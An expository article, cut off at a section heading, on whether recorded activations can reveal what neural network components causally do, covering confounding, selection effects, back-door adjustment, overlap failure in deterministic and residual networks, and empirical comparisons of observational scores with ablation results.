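# Identifying the causal roles of neural network components from observational activation data

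## What is a causal role, and what data could reveal it?

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a long sequence of simple numerical operations. A language model, for instance, takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or word fragment) that might come next. Along the way, each part of the network outputs numbers, called activations, that later parts take as input. A component is any part whose activation someone can record and change: a neuron (a single unit), an attention head (a part that moves information from earlier positions in a text to later ones), the output of a whole layer, or a direction in activation space (a weighted combination of many neurons' values).

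Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the insides of trained networks, want to know what such components do. The easiest approach is to run the network on many inputs, store the activations and look for patterns. For example, one neuron's activation might rise on French text, or activation along some direction might be high whenever the model declines to answer. The problem of identifying causal roles from observational data is whether such patterns can establish what a component does. This problem is unusual because a network is a computer program that its owner can open and alter at will. The answer also depends a good deal on what "does" means.

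### The network as a causal model

The usual way to make the question precise borrows a tool from statistics. A structural causal model consists of a set of variables, a function for each variable that computes it from its direct causes, and a probability distribution over the inputs from outside. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper about false discoveries in the field, spells out how a network fits this mould. The activations and outputs are the inner ("endogenous") variables. The network's inputs are the outer ("exogenous") variables U, and their distribution P(U) represents the behaviour under study: arithmetic prompts, say, or images from one domain. Every inner variable then obeys an equation of the form

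Vᵢ = fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

where PAᵢ stands for the inner variables that feed directly into Vᵢ, and Uᵢ for any outside input that does. The functions fᵢ are the network's own layers and attention operations. Draw an arrow from each variable to the ones that take it in, and the result is the network's computation graph. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for damage, puts the identity in a section title: "the compute graph is the causal graph". According to *Look Before You Leap* (2023), Vig and colleagues in 2020 and Geiger and colleagues in 2021 started this way of working.

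Causal models fit neural networks unusually well because a network has none of the unmeasured variation found among patients in a drug trial. Using a three-layer example, Asiaee (2026) notes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that once the input and the intervention are fixed, every activation is fixed too. All the randomness in recorded activations therefore comes from the choice of inputs. A correlation between two activations depends on both the network and the prompts, and it can vanish when the prompts change even though every function inside the network stays the same.

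The causal graph is also known in advance, but this is less helpful than it sounds. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) observes that in a plain layered network, intervening on a neuron reveals a link to all the neurons downstream of it, which merely reproduces the architecture. The open questions are how much a component matters, on which inputs, and as part of what procedure.

A toy network is enough to give these ideas concrete values. It has two inputs, X1 and X2, each a bit (0 or 1). Component A copies X1, component B copies X2, and some rule g computes the output Y from the two components:

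A = X1, B = X2, Y = g(A, B)

The rule might be AND (Y is 1 when both components are 1), OR (Y is 1 when at least one is), or XOR (Y is 1 when they differ), or it might ignore one component. There are sixteen possible rules.

### Three claims about a role

Someone who calls a neuron "the French neuron" could be making a claim about what determines the neuron's activation, how changing that activation affects the output, or, most ambitiously, which step of an algorithm the neuron carries out. A component's causal role covers all three, and evidence for one claim can provide very little support for the others.

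In the toy network, X1 sets A regardless of the rule g. The effect of A on Y depends entirely on g, and is zero if g ignores A. A complete list of the inputs that switch A on is therefore compatible with any effect of A on Y, including none.

Real models show the same split. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) examined directions that sparse autoencoders had found in Gemma 2, a family of language models from Google. A sparse autoencoder is a second model, trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. For each direction, they projected it straight onto the model's vocabulary and listed the 20 tokens it promotes most. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the direction that also appear in this list. The output score measures how much a token from the list gains in rank and probability when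 they amplify the direction on a neutral prompt.

One direction responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of about five millionths. Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect related to the concept, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another direction had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and at the right strength it produced fluent sentences about hair. Across a sample of 100 directions per layer in two sizes of the model, high input scores clustered in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third. Few directions scored high on both. Because both scores rely on the same projection onto the vocabulary, an input score of 0 shows only that the tokens that trigger a direction differ from the tokens it promotes. Something other than the word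 "hair" sets the activation of the "hair" direction.

Sometimes what activates a direction and what it promotes make sense only together. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a direction that is active mainly on sentences about competitive business and finance, and that promotes the concept of war. Together, these suggest trade wars and bidding wars. The researchers also compared ways of having a language model write such descriptions. Descriptions based on the texts that most strongly activate a direction were generally better at predicting what triggers it than descriptions based on the tokens it promotes, but worse at predicting what amplifying it does. The gaps were often large, up to 15–30%, and descriptions that used both kinds of information did best overall.

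The claim about an algorithm requires more than a trigger and an effect. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the word "mechanistic" in this field, give the example of induction heads. Given the text "ABABA", a language model can predict "B" with the help of attention heads that find an earlier "A" and others that attend to the token after it. Finding the earlier "A" is a step in a procedure, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that a full causal account would also have to explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to "B" to predicting it.

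To state such a claim exactly, we must also write down the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) represents a proposed algorithm as a second deterministic causal model, with input nodes, output nodes and inner nodes for the intermediate quantities. The claim is then that a network component plays the part of one of the inner nodes. How to define "plays the part of" is the subject of causal abstraction, the theory of when a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a complicated one. Asiaee similarly separates claims that a component supports a behaviour from claims that a simpler model matches the network.

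### Watching, changing and asking "what if"

Observational data are inputs, activations and outputs recorded from unmodified runs. An intervention sets an activation to a chosen value during a run and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. The notation for this, do(A = a), comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In the equations, do(A = a) replaces the function that normally computes A with the constant a. In the graph, as *The Hydra Effect* explains, it removes the arrows into A. The arrows out of A stay, so everything downstream responds to the new value.

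*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives the example of a small network for a true-or-false task. When the input is (0, 1), the network's first hidden unit is −0.34 and its output is −1.2, which counts as "false" because it is below zero. Setting that hidden unit to 1.34 on the same input changes the output to 0.48, which counts as "true".

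E[Y | A = 1] is the average output over the runs in which A happened to be 1, so it also reflects whatever else tended to be true in those runs. E[Y | do(A = 1)] is the average output when we intervene to set A to 1 in every run. The two averages can differ when A and Y share a common cause, called a confounder.

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to a language model's refusal of harmful requests. Let y be 1 if the model refuses a prompt and 0 if it complies, and let h be its internal state at some layer.

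At the level of association, a researcher runs many prompts, records h and y, and tests whether h predicts refusal, that is, whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). Even if it does, this layer may have no part in producing refusals, because earlier layers might encode some other concept that affects both h and whether the model refuses.

At the level of intervention, the researcher replaces h with a chosen state h′ and compares p(y | do(h = h′)) with the ordinary refusal rate. If the two differ, changing this layer changes refusal on the prompts tried. The model may also produce refusals in other ways, and the result may not hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

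A counterfactual question is about a single occasion. For example, if a jailbreak worked and the log contains the prompt, the internal state and the harmful reply, we can ask what change to the internal state would have made the model refuse that time. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) describes answering such questions by inferring the values of the outside variables from what was observed, then applying the intervention to the model with those values in place.

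Joshi and colleagues warn that evidence from one level does not support claims at the next. They also regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable in practice, which seems too pessimistic for raw activations. The network is deterministic and its only outside variable is the input, which the log contains, so rerunning the same prompt with the changed activation gives the counterfactual output. (A language model usually picks its tokens at random from the probabilities it computes, so one has to reuse the same random draws or compare probabilities instead of words.) Their pessimism is more justified for counterfactuals about concepts. We can't directly test whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, because the network's equations don't specify which activations amount to recognising harm.

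### What it takes for data to settle a question

Before asking whether data can answer a question, one needs to fix the exact quantity that would count as the answer. This quantity is the estimand. For the effect of A on Y in the toy network, a natural choice is

E[Y | do(A = 1)] − E[Y | do(A = 0)]

averaged over the inputs. Let q be the probability that X2 is 1. If the rule is AND, forcing A to 1 makes Y equal to B, forcing A to 0 makes Y equal to 0, and the effect is q. The same network therefore gives different answers for different input distributions. If the rule is XOR, the effect is 1 − 2q. At q = ½ this is zero, even though flipping A flips the output on every single input! "A has no average effect" and "A always makes a difference" are both true, and they answer different questions. Asiaee accordingly asks researchers to declare both the distribution of inputs and the distribution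 of interventions that a reported number averages over.

An estimand is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind available, together with the assumptions, would leave only one possible value for it. More data reduces the noise in an estimate from a small sample, but more data of the same kind does not help if the estimand is not identifiable. Explanations that fit the available evidence equally well form an equivalence class, and the estimand is identifiable only if it has the same value under all of them.

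Suppose that in a log from the toy network, the bits X1 and X2 were always equal, and the output always matched them. All three were 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Four of the sixteen possible rules fit this log perfectly.

| Rule for Y | Average effect of A | Y on input (0, 0) under do(A = 1) | Y on input (1, 1) under do(A = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y = B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
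| Y = A AND B | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Y = A OR B | ½ | 1 | 1 |

The effect of A could be total, absent or in between, and a million more lines of the same log would not narrow it down, because A never varies while B stays fixed. Statisticians call this a lack of overlap. Two modified runs, with one intervention on each recorded input, would identify the right rule, because each rule gives a different pair of values in the last two columns.

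### Who can find out what

How much the limits of observation matter depends on a researcher's access to the network. A researcher who has only stored activations can compute any correlation in them, but needs further assumptions to infer a causal effect. One who can intervene on the network can measure effects by experiment, even through an interface that hides the parameters. One who has the weights, the learned numbers that define each function fᵢ, has the equations themselves and, with suitable hardware, can also record as many activations and run as many interventions as time allows.

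Anyone who can run and edit a network can thus compute any component's effect for any input. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) go further and remark that in an obvious sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model. They contrast networks with brains, weather and economies because researchers can measure and manipulate a network's smallest variables with perfect precision. But the low-level facts don't provide an account of the computation that a person can follow. Researchers who have the weights can therefore check the first two claims about a role by calculation, but they still need an argument for the claim about an algorithm.

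Investigators sometimes rely on observation because they have only recorded activations, for instance when an outside investigator receives the recordings without the model, or when the operator has since deleted the model.

More often the obstacle is the number of interventions. Arad and colleagues used autoencoders with about 16,000 directions for each of the 26 layers of the smaller Gemma 2 model, which makes over 400,000 components. Their output score needs one run per direction, which is manageable. Estimating an average effect over many prompts takes more runs. For a score between 0 and 1, getting within 0.05 of the true average with 95% confidence takes 738 runs per direction by a standard bound that Asiaee uses, or roughly 300 million for the whole set. Components can also act jointly, as A and B do under AND, and the set contains more than 80 billion pairs, not counting larger groups.

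The limits also apply to readers, who usually have only what a paper reports. Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, grading the method behind each claim and the claim's wording on Pearl's three levels. Thirty-six of the claims rested on observational methods, and 23 of those used wording that the study places at the counterfactual level, such as "encodes" or "represents". Overall, 53.5% of the claims had stronger wording than their method supports. That figure is uncertain because seven language models did the grading, and they agreed only moderately on how strong a claim's wording was (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The figure drops to 47.0% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are excused, and many authors who write "encodes" may mean only that a property can be read off the activations.

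## Why can a component correlate with the output without affecting it?

A network computes all its activations from the same input. French text tends to contain both accented letters and words like "les", so a neuron that responds to the accents and a neuron that responds to the words will be active together. Both will correlate with a French continuation, even if later layers ignore one of them. The language of the text is a confounder, as is any earlier activation that affects both a component and the output. In a plain layered network, neurons in the same layer have no connections to each other, so any correlation between them comes entirely from the input and earlier layers.

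The toy network from the previous section shows how large the error can be. Let X1 and X2 now be real numbers with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. As before, A copies X1 and B copies X2, and this time Y = B, so the network ignores A. Regressing Y on A gives the slope

Cov(A, Y) / Var(A) = Cov(X1, X2) / 1 = 0.9

The effect of A on the output is exactly zero, even though A accounts for 81% of the output's variance and so looks like a strong candidate for a cause from the recordings alone. The intervention do(A = a) leaves B unchanged, so the average output is 0 for every choice of a.

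More generally, if Y = αA + βB, regressing Y on A alone gives a slope of α + 0.9β, which includes most of B's effect as well as A's. The slope is therefore 0.9 both for a network that uses only B (α = 0, β = 1) and for one that uses only A (α = 0.9, β = 0). Adding B to the regression would separate the two effects here, but this works only under certain conditions. The slope also depends on the prompts. If X1 and X2 correlate at −0.9 instead, the network with Y = B gives a slope of −0.9.

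### Keeping only the successes

Filtering examples by the model's output can create correlations between components that are otherwise uncorrelated. Researchers often filter this way by restricting an analysis to prompts that the model gets right, because they want to know how it does the task. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), for example, averages an attention head's output over 200 examples that the model predicts successfully.

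Suppose A and B are independent fair bits, Y = A OR B, and Y = 1 stands for a correct answer. The four combinations of A and B are equally likely. Keeping only the runs with Y = 1 removes (0, 0) and leaves three combinations with probability ⅓ each:

E[A] = E[B] = ⅔ and E[AB] = ⅓

Cov(A, B) = ⅓ − ⅔ × ⅔ = −1/9

Var(A) = Var(B) = ⅔ × ⅓ = 2/9

Corr(A, B) = (−1/9) / (2/9) = −½

If A was 0 on a successful run, B must have been 1. Someone looking only at successful runs might conclude that A suppresses B, although neither influences the other. If the network had a second output that copied B, A would have a correlation of −½ with that output in the successful runs while having no effect on it. Selecting only successful runs also raises the mean of A from ½ to ⅔, which matters if a researcher then uses that mean as the replacement value in an ablation.

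### Effects that leave no correlation

The opposite error is also possible. Let A and B be independent fair bits again, with Y = A XOR B. Y is 1 in half of the runs where A is 0 and in half of the runs where A is 1, so the covariance is

E[AY] − E[A]E[Y] = ¼ − ½ × ½ = 0

A more flexible measure of dependence, such as mutual information, would also be zero, because A alone carries no information about Y. Yet flipping A flips Y on every run, as the previous section noted. Changing A from 0 to 1 raises Y when B is 0 and lowers it when B is 1, so these effects cancel on average. This happens even without confounding.

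Effects can also cancel within a single run. Suppose A feeds the output Y directly and also feeds a component C = −A, with Y = A + C + B and A and B independent. Raising A by 1 adds 1 to Y directly and subtracts 1 through C, so A has no correlation with Y. Even an ordinary intervention on A leaves Y unchanged, because C changes too. The two effects appear only when someone holds C at its old value while raising A.

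Confounding can also cancel out an effect. If Y = B − 0.9A in the network with inputs correlated at 0.9, the slope of Y on A is −0.9 + 0.9 = 0, even though raising A by 1 always lowers Y by 0.9.

These networks are all contrived. To find out how misleading correlations are in trained networks, researchers have scored components from recorded activations and then ablated the same components.

### Class-selective units in image classifiers

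Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, made an influential early comparison. For each unit in an image classifier they computed

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average on all the other classes. A score of 1 means that only one class activates the unit. They then fixed each unit at zero and measured the damage to the network's performance on test images.

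In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Replacing selectivity with mutual information gave similar results.

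Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed the finding for overall accuracy but showed that it depends on which effect is measured. Their network sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, and one of its units was selective for beds. Ablating that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss on one class out of 365 lowers the average by about 0.06 points, and small gains on some other classes offset part of the losses.

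Ablating more selective units tended to do more damage to the worst-hit class. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to predict, from a unit's selectivity scores, which class its ablation would hurt most. The classifier was right 38% of the time on copies of the network it had not seen, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. A unit's selectivity for a class is therefore decent evidence about its effects on particular classes, but poor evidence about its average effect across classes.

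Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need selective units by adding a term to the training objective that penalised selectivity, rather than by ablating units. One network lost almost all of its selectivity while its accuracy fell by about 2%, and another's accuracy rose by more than 2% when its units became less selective. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity appears to matter for learning in the first epochs. These experiments compare networks trained in different ways, so they can't show what a given selective unit does in a network that has it.

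### Comparisons in language models

Neuroscientists find brain regions for a skill by contrasting activity on two kinds of task, a procedure called a localizer. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, applied this procedure to 11 language models and 5 vision-language models. They contrasted ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs to find units for reasoning about other minds, and hard sums with easy ones to find units for mathematics. They then set the top 1% of units to zero and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from ablating random units or the least active ones.

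Ablating the top units did not hurt performance significantly more on any of the six benchmarks. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, ablating the least active units hurt performance more than ablating the top units. Ablating the units from the arithmetic contrast even hurt performance on stories about other minds more than ablating the units from the false-belief contrast.

It seems likely that the models Jamaa and colleagues studied had specialised units for these skills and that the contrasts failed to find them. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this, though its models and tasks were different. Han, Andreas and colleagues selected neurons by attribution patching, which quickly approximates the effect of patching each one. Ablating the top 0.1% for one social-reasoning task cut accuracy by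 an average of 7.9% on other social-reasoning tasks and 2.0% on tasks from other domains. For formal reasoning, the figures were 32.0% and 3.0%.

Han and colleagues credit AlKhamissi and colleagues with showing that the units a language localizer selects have a causal role in language tasks. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) disputes this conclusion on the grounds that the localizer may have picked out neurons with unusually large activations, and that setting those to zero could harm almost any ability.

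In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested a different observational score. People and models completed the same abstract patterns, such as AAABAAA, which continues with B. The researchers scored each attention head by how closely its outputs resembled EEG recordings of the people's brain activity. They also estimated how much patching each head's output into a scrambled prompt helped the model answer correctly. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between the two scores averaged 0.017 and never exceeded 0.077.

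The brain score was still of some use in identifying heads that mattered. Removing heads in order of brain score lowered accuracy by up to 12.8 percentage points more than removing random heads, and did more damage than random removal in 15 of the 17 models. The largest difference from random removal was 20.7 points for another observational score, which measured how consistently a head distinguished the abstract patterns across different formats, and 42.6 points for the patching score. A correlation across thousands of heads can be close to zero even when the highest-scoring heads matter somewhat as a group.

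Some heads that looked relevant mattered very little. One common type attended to the symbol that appears only once in the pattern, which is also where people tended to look. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 800 such heads lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically lowered it to below 50%. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026) found a similar result outside language, in Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. Disrupting the heads whose attention best matched known gene regulation had no effect on the model's predictions.

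*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) compared an observational and a causal ranking of neurons, defined as single dimensions of an attention head's output. Five language models had to copy a domain name or IP address from a record in the prompt. The observational ranking ordered neurons by how much their activations revealed about whether the prompt was a copying task or an arithmetic question. The causal ranking ordered them by how much ablating each one lowered the log-probability of the right answer.

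The rankings had the same top neuron in only one of the five models. In three others, the top head was the same but the top neurons differed, and one of those three models had only one candidate head. In the fifth model, the top heads differed. Some disagreement is expected because a neuron can encode the type of task without helping to find the address.

Kadir and colleagues also saw a correlation change sign. In the model where the rankings chose different heads, the neuron with the largest causal effect, used as a detector, separated copying prompts from the rest perfectly on held-out data (an AUC of 1.000, where 0.5 is chance). On records from another source, mixed with trivia questions, the same detector scored 0.285, well below chance. The weights were the same in both tests, just as they were in the toy network when its slope went from 0.9 to −0.9.

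### When one kind of head stands in for another

Confounding can also mislead researchers who run interventions if they use observational data to decide which components to group together. Induction heads, which help a model continue repeated text, were long the leading explanation for few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task. Induction heads are identified by their attention pattern on repeated random tokens, and function vector heads by a patching experiment.

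In 12 models, Yin and Steinhardt found that the top 2% of heads by induction score barely overlapped with the top 2% by function vector score, and seven models had no shared heads. The scores were still related, as function vector heads typically scored around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Ablating the top induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads. But when the top 2% of function vector heads were spared, ablating induction heads did about as much damage as random ablation in models above a billion parameters. Sparing the top induction heads did not similarly reduce the damage from ablating function vector heads.

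This suggests that induction heads appeared to matter because a few of them also scored high as function vector heads. However, the test somewhat favors function vector heads because their score itself measures causal effect on few-shot tasks, although Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for scoring and testing. The result also depends on the outcome measured. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads for how much better the model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

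### Where correlation did predict the effect

Observational scores have also had clear successes. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied sparse autoencoder directions in GPT-2 on sentences where the model has to name the recipient of something. Each direction was selective for one recipient's name at the position where the model gives its answer. Before ablation, the model's preference for the right name averaged 3.71 logits (units of log-odds) over the whole test set. Ablating a direction reduced this preference by 0.67 logits on prompts with that direction's name and had almost no effect on other prompts.

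*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) selected neurons that respond to one sense of an ambiguous word, such as "match". In models of up to 345 million parameters, ablating these neurons changed the output distribution three to five times as much as ablating comparable groups of neurons. In models of 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1. The absolute changes were small. In GPT-2, removing the neurons for one sense made sentences with that sense harder to predict and barely affected sentences with the other sense.

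In both studies, as with the bed unit, the researchers looked for an effect on the inputs the component was selective for. Jamaa and colleagues looked for effects on broad benchmarks, and a contrast between hard and easy sums may have little to do with most MATH problems. How closely the outcome matches what the score measures could explain much of the difference in results. When Zhou and colleagues kept the same units and ablations and changed only the outcome, from overall accuracy to accuracy on the worst-hit class, selectivity went from a poor predictor of damage to a reasonably good one.

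Faulty ablations may explain some of the failures. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared a naive way of zeroing attention heads with a corrected one, which acts before the layer mixes the heads' outputs. On a copying task, the two sets of measured effects correlated at 0.057 and shared none of their top five heads. The corrected effects were repeatable, with a rank correlation of 0.974 between separate sets of prompts. An observational score that agreed perfectly with the corrected effects would have appeared to fail if tested against the naive ones.

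## Can adjusting for other activations remove the confounding?

In the toy network with Y = αA + βB, regressing Y on A alone mixed the two effects, and adding B to the regression separated them. Statisticians call this adjustment. It means comparing only runs in which the confounder has the same value, and then averaging the comparisons. Pearl's back-door formula states the idea for any set of variables Z:

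p(y | do(a)) = Σ_z p(y | a, z) p(z)

Recordings can supply every term on the right-hand side. The two sides are equal if two conditions hold. First, Z must block every back-door path, meaning every route between A and Y that starts with an arrow into A, and must contain nothing that A affects. In the toy network with correlated inputs, the only such route runs from A back to the inputs and forward through B to Y, so holding B fixed blocks it. Second, p(a | z) must be above zero for every z that occurs, a condition called overlap. Otherwise, p(y | a, z) is conditioned on a combination of a and z that never occurs.

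Suppose the inputs are bits that agree in 90% of runs, each is 1 half the time, and Y = A AND B. The output averages 0.9 when A is 1 and 0 when A is 0, a difference of 0.9. This difference is 0 among runs with B = 0 and 1 among runs with B = 1, so the formula gives ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½, which is the true effect. If the inputs always agree, as in the log with four possible rules, the formula needs runs with A = 1 and B = 0, but there are none, and no other formula would help. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (Chen and Darwiche, 2024) shows that even with every variable recorded, an effect of this kind is identifiable given overlap but not identifiable without any such condition.

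In medicine, researchers usually worry about the first requirement, because a patient's genes or habits may affect both treatment and recovery without appearing in the data. Anyone who runs a network can record every common cause of two activations. The earlier-layer confounder that Joshi and colleagues warned of is therefore a problem only if just the later layer was recorded, but networks still have trouble with overlap.

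### Why blocking the paths tends to fix A

The consequences for networks follow by derivation from the formula and the wiring, so they do not depend on any experiment.

Adjusting for the whole input x blocks every back-door path, because all the variation in a run comes from the input. But A is a function of x, so p(a | x) is 1 for one value of A and 0 for all others, and we can't compare different values of A at the same input. Adjusting for A's parents, the variables that feed directly into it, also blocks every back-door path but fails for the same reason, since the parents determine A too.

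Other estimation methods have the same problem. *Adapting Neural Networks for the Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Shi, Blei and Veitch, 2019) builds on the standard result that one can adjust for the propensity score, the probability that A = 1 given z, instead of all of z. If A is a bit and z is the input, this probability equals A, so it is always 0 or 1. Adjusting for it would mean comparing runs with different values of A while holding A fixed, which is impossible. Methods that divide by the propensity would have to divide by zero.

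Under Chen and Darwiche's rule for this kind of determinism, an adjustment set that contains all the parents of a deterministic variable effectively contains the variable too. In a network, adjusting for the input therefore amounts to adjusting for every activation at once. They also show that determinism can help, because a deterministic variable need not be recorded if its parents are. This makes the paths easier to block, but blocking them was not the difficulty here.

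A smaller adjustment set might be enough. In a plain layered network without skip connections (links that bypass a layer), everything that reaches the output passes through every layer. Any back-door path from A to the output must therefore pass through another unit in A's layer. Adjusting for all the other units in the layer blocks these paths, and A affects none of those units, so this set meets the first requirement. Overlap then requires two inputs that give A different values but all the other units the same values, which is impossible if the other units determine the input.

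There may be some overlap for a narrow layer, or for one whose units are often exactly zero. A wide layer of real-valued units will very rarely take exactly the same values twice. With continuous activations, even defining overlap needs care, because any exact value has probability zero. According to *Notes on Forré's Notion of Conditional Independence and Causal Calculus* (2026), an identification result can then hold for almost all values without holding at every one. This matters if we want the effect of setting A to exactly zero.

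Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, are the best-understood case of how much activations reveal about the input. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never produce the same internal state at the last token. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their states is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It is not zero everywhere, because at least one choice of weights gives the two prompts different states. Randomly chosen initial weights therefore fall outside the zero set with probability one, and gradient descent does not move them into it. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six language models, none of which found two prompts with the same state.

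The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues assumes smooth activation functions and exact real numbers, but models run at finite precision. It would also fail if two tokens had identical embeddings. Still, matching runs on a full last-token state in practice means matching on the prompt, and the prompt fixes A. The theorem covers the full state vector, while adjustment would use the vector without A. Dropping one coordinate out of hundreds probably changes little, because the argument needs only one choice of weights at which the remaining coordinates differ. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the result from internal states to output probabilities.

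### The extra path in a residual network

Transformers also have skip connections, which make matters worse. Each layer reads a running total called the residual stream and adds its own output to it. Reduced to one component, the structure is

A = f(R), S = R + A, Y = g(S)

where R is the stream that A reads and S is the stream afterwards. R reaches the output through S without passing through A, so there is a back-door path A ← R → S → Y. S can't be in the adjustment set because A affects it. That leaves R, and R determines A. The width of the layer no longer matters, as the two requirements conflict even if R is a single number.

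Adjustment can still work if A reads only one part of the stream and the later layers ignore that part. Adjusting for the rest of the stream then blocks the path and can leave A free to vary. But this requires knowing that the later layers ignore the part A reads, which may be impossible to learn from recordings.

If A still varies after adjustment, the variation must come from some property W of the input that the adjustment set misses. The estimate is right only if W affects the output only through A. A coarse adjustment set can therefore restore overlap but also let some of the confounding back in. For example, if we adjust only for the language of the prompt, the "French neuron" will still vary plenty among French prompts, so there is overlap, but whatever makes it vary, such as the number of accented letters, may also affect the output by other routes.

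Reconstructing the confounder from the activations doesn't avoid the problem. *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2019) proves that if a hidden common cause can be recovered from the variables it influences, overlap fails for interventions on all those variables together. It fails because different values of the confounder never occur with the same combination of values for those variables.

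Statisticians distinguish combinations that are impossible from combinations that happen to be missing from a sample. *Positivity* (2022) connects this distinction to what is identifiable and what can be estimated in practice. Combinations of the second kind are easier to obtain. For example, if accents and French words always occur together in a log, a researcher who can run the network can write French sentences without accents. These are still unmodified runs, and they may break the correlation. But if a set of activations determines A, no choice of prompts can separate A from that set.

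### What assumptions can buy

Extra assumptions can stand in for missing comparisons. The most familiar is linearity. Let Y = αA + βB + e, where e collects the influence of components outside the regression and is uncorrelated with A and B. Let A and B have variance 1 and correlation r. A regression on both estimates α from the part of A that B does not predict, A − rB, whose variance is

Var(A − rB) = 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r²

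With less variation to work with, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²) compared with uncorrelated inputs.

| Correlation r | Growth in variance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 50 |
| 1 | not identifiable |

If component A's activation has a correlation of r = 0.99 with that of the other component in the regression, a researcher needs about 50 times as many runs to estimate A's effect as precisely as if the two were uncorrelated. This factor is 1/(1 − r²). With many other components in the regression, r² becomes the share of A's variance that they jointly predict. If the rest of a layer predicts 99.9% of it, the researcher needs 1,000 times as many runs.

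At r = 1, A and B are equal, so every pair of coefficients with the same sum fits equally well. *Causal Estimation with Functional Confounders* (Puli, Perotte and Ranganath, 2021) studies the general case, where the confounder can be computed from the treatment. Its motivating example is genetics, where researchers infer a person's ancestry, the confounder, from the same gene variants whose effects they want to measure. All the variables are recorded, but overlap fails, and without further assumptions the effect of setting all the variants is not identifiable.

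If we assume Y is linear in A and B, regression can give an answer even when B completely determines A, provided the relationship between them is curved. Suppose a network has a single input X, symmetric around zero, with B = X and A = X². A and B are uncorrelated, so a regression of Y on both can estimate a separate coefficient for each. If Y = A, it finds a coefficient of 1 on A and 0 on B, which is correct. But a network that computes Y = B² and ignores A would produce exactly the same recordings, and so the same coefficients. The answer therefore depends entirely on the assumption of linearity, which the data offer no way to check.

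More flexible models have the same weakness. To make a partial dependence plot, one fits any function that predicts Y from A and the other variables, then varies A while keeping the others at their recorded values, and averages the predictions for each value of A. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the plot estimates a causal effect if the other variables satisfy the back-door criterion. It also notes that the plot recovers A's part of the fitted function, up to a constant, if that function is the sum of one part that depends only on A and another that depends only on the other variables. But where overlap fails, the plot relies on predictions for combinations of values that never occurred, so two functions that fit the recordings equally well can give different plots.

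Readers therefore need to know what assumptions a causal claim rests on, but interpretability papers rarely make these easy to find. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), Lin and Liu examined ten papers chosen to cover the field's main methods. None had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed some of them.

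### When the wiring supplies the assumption

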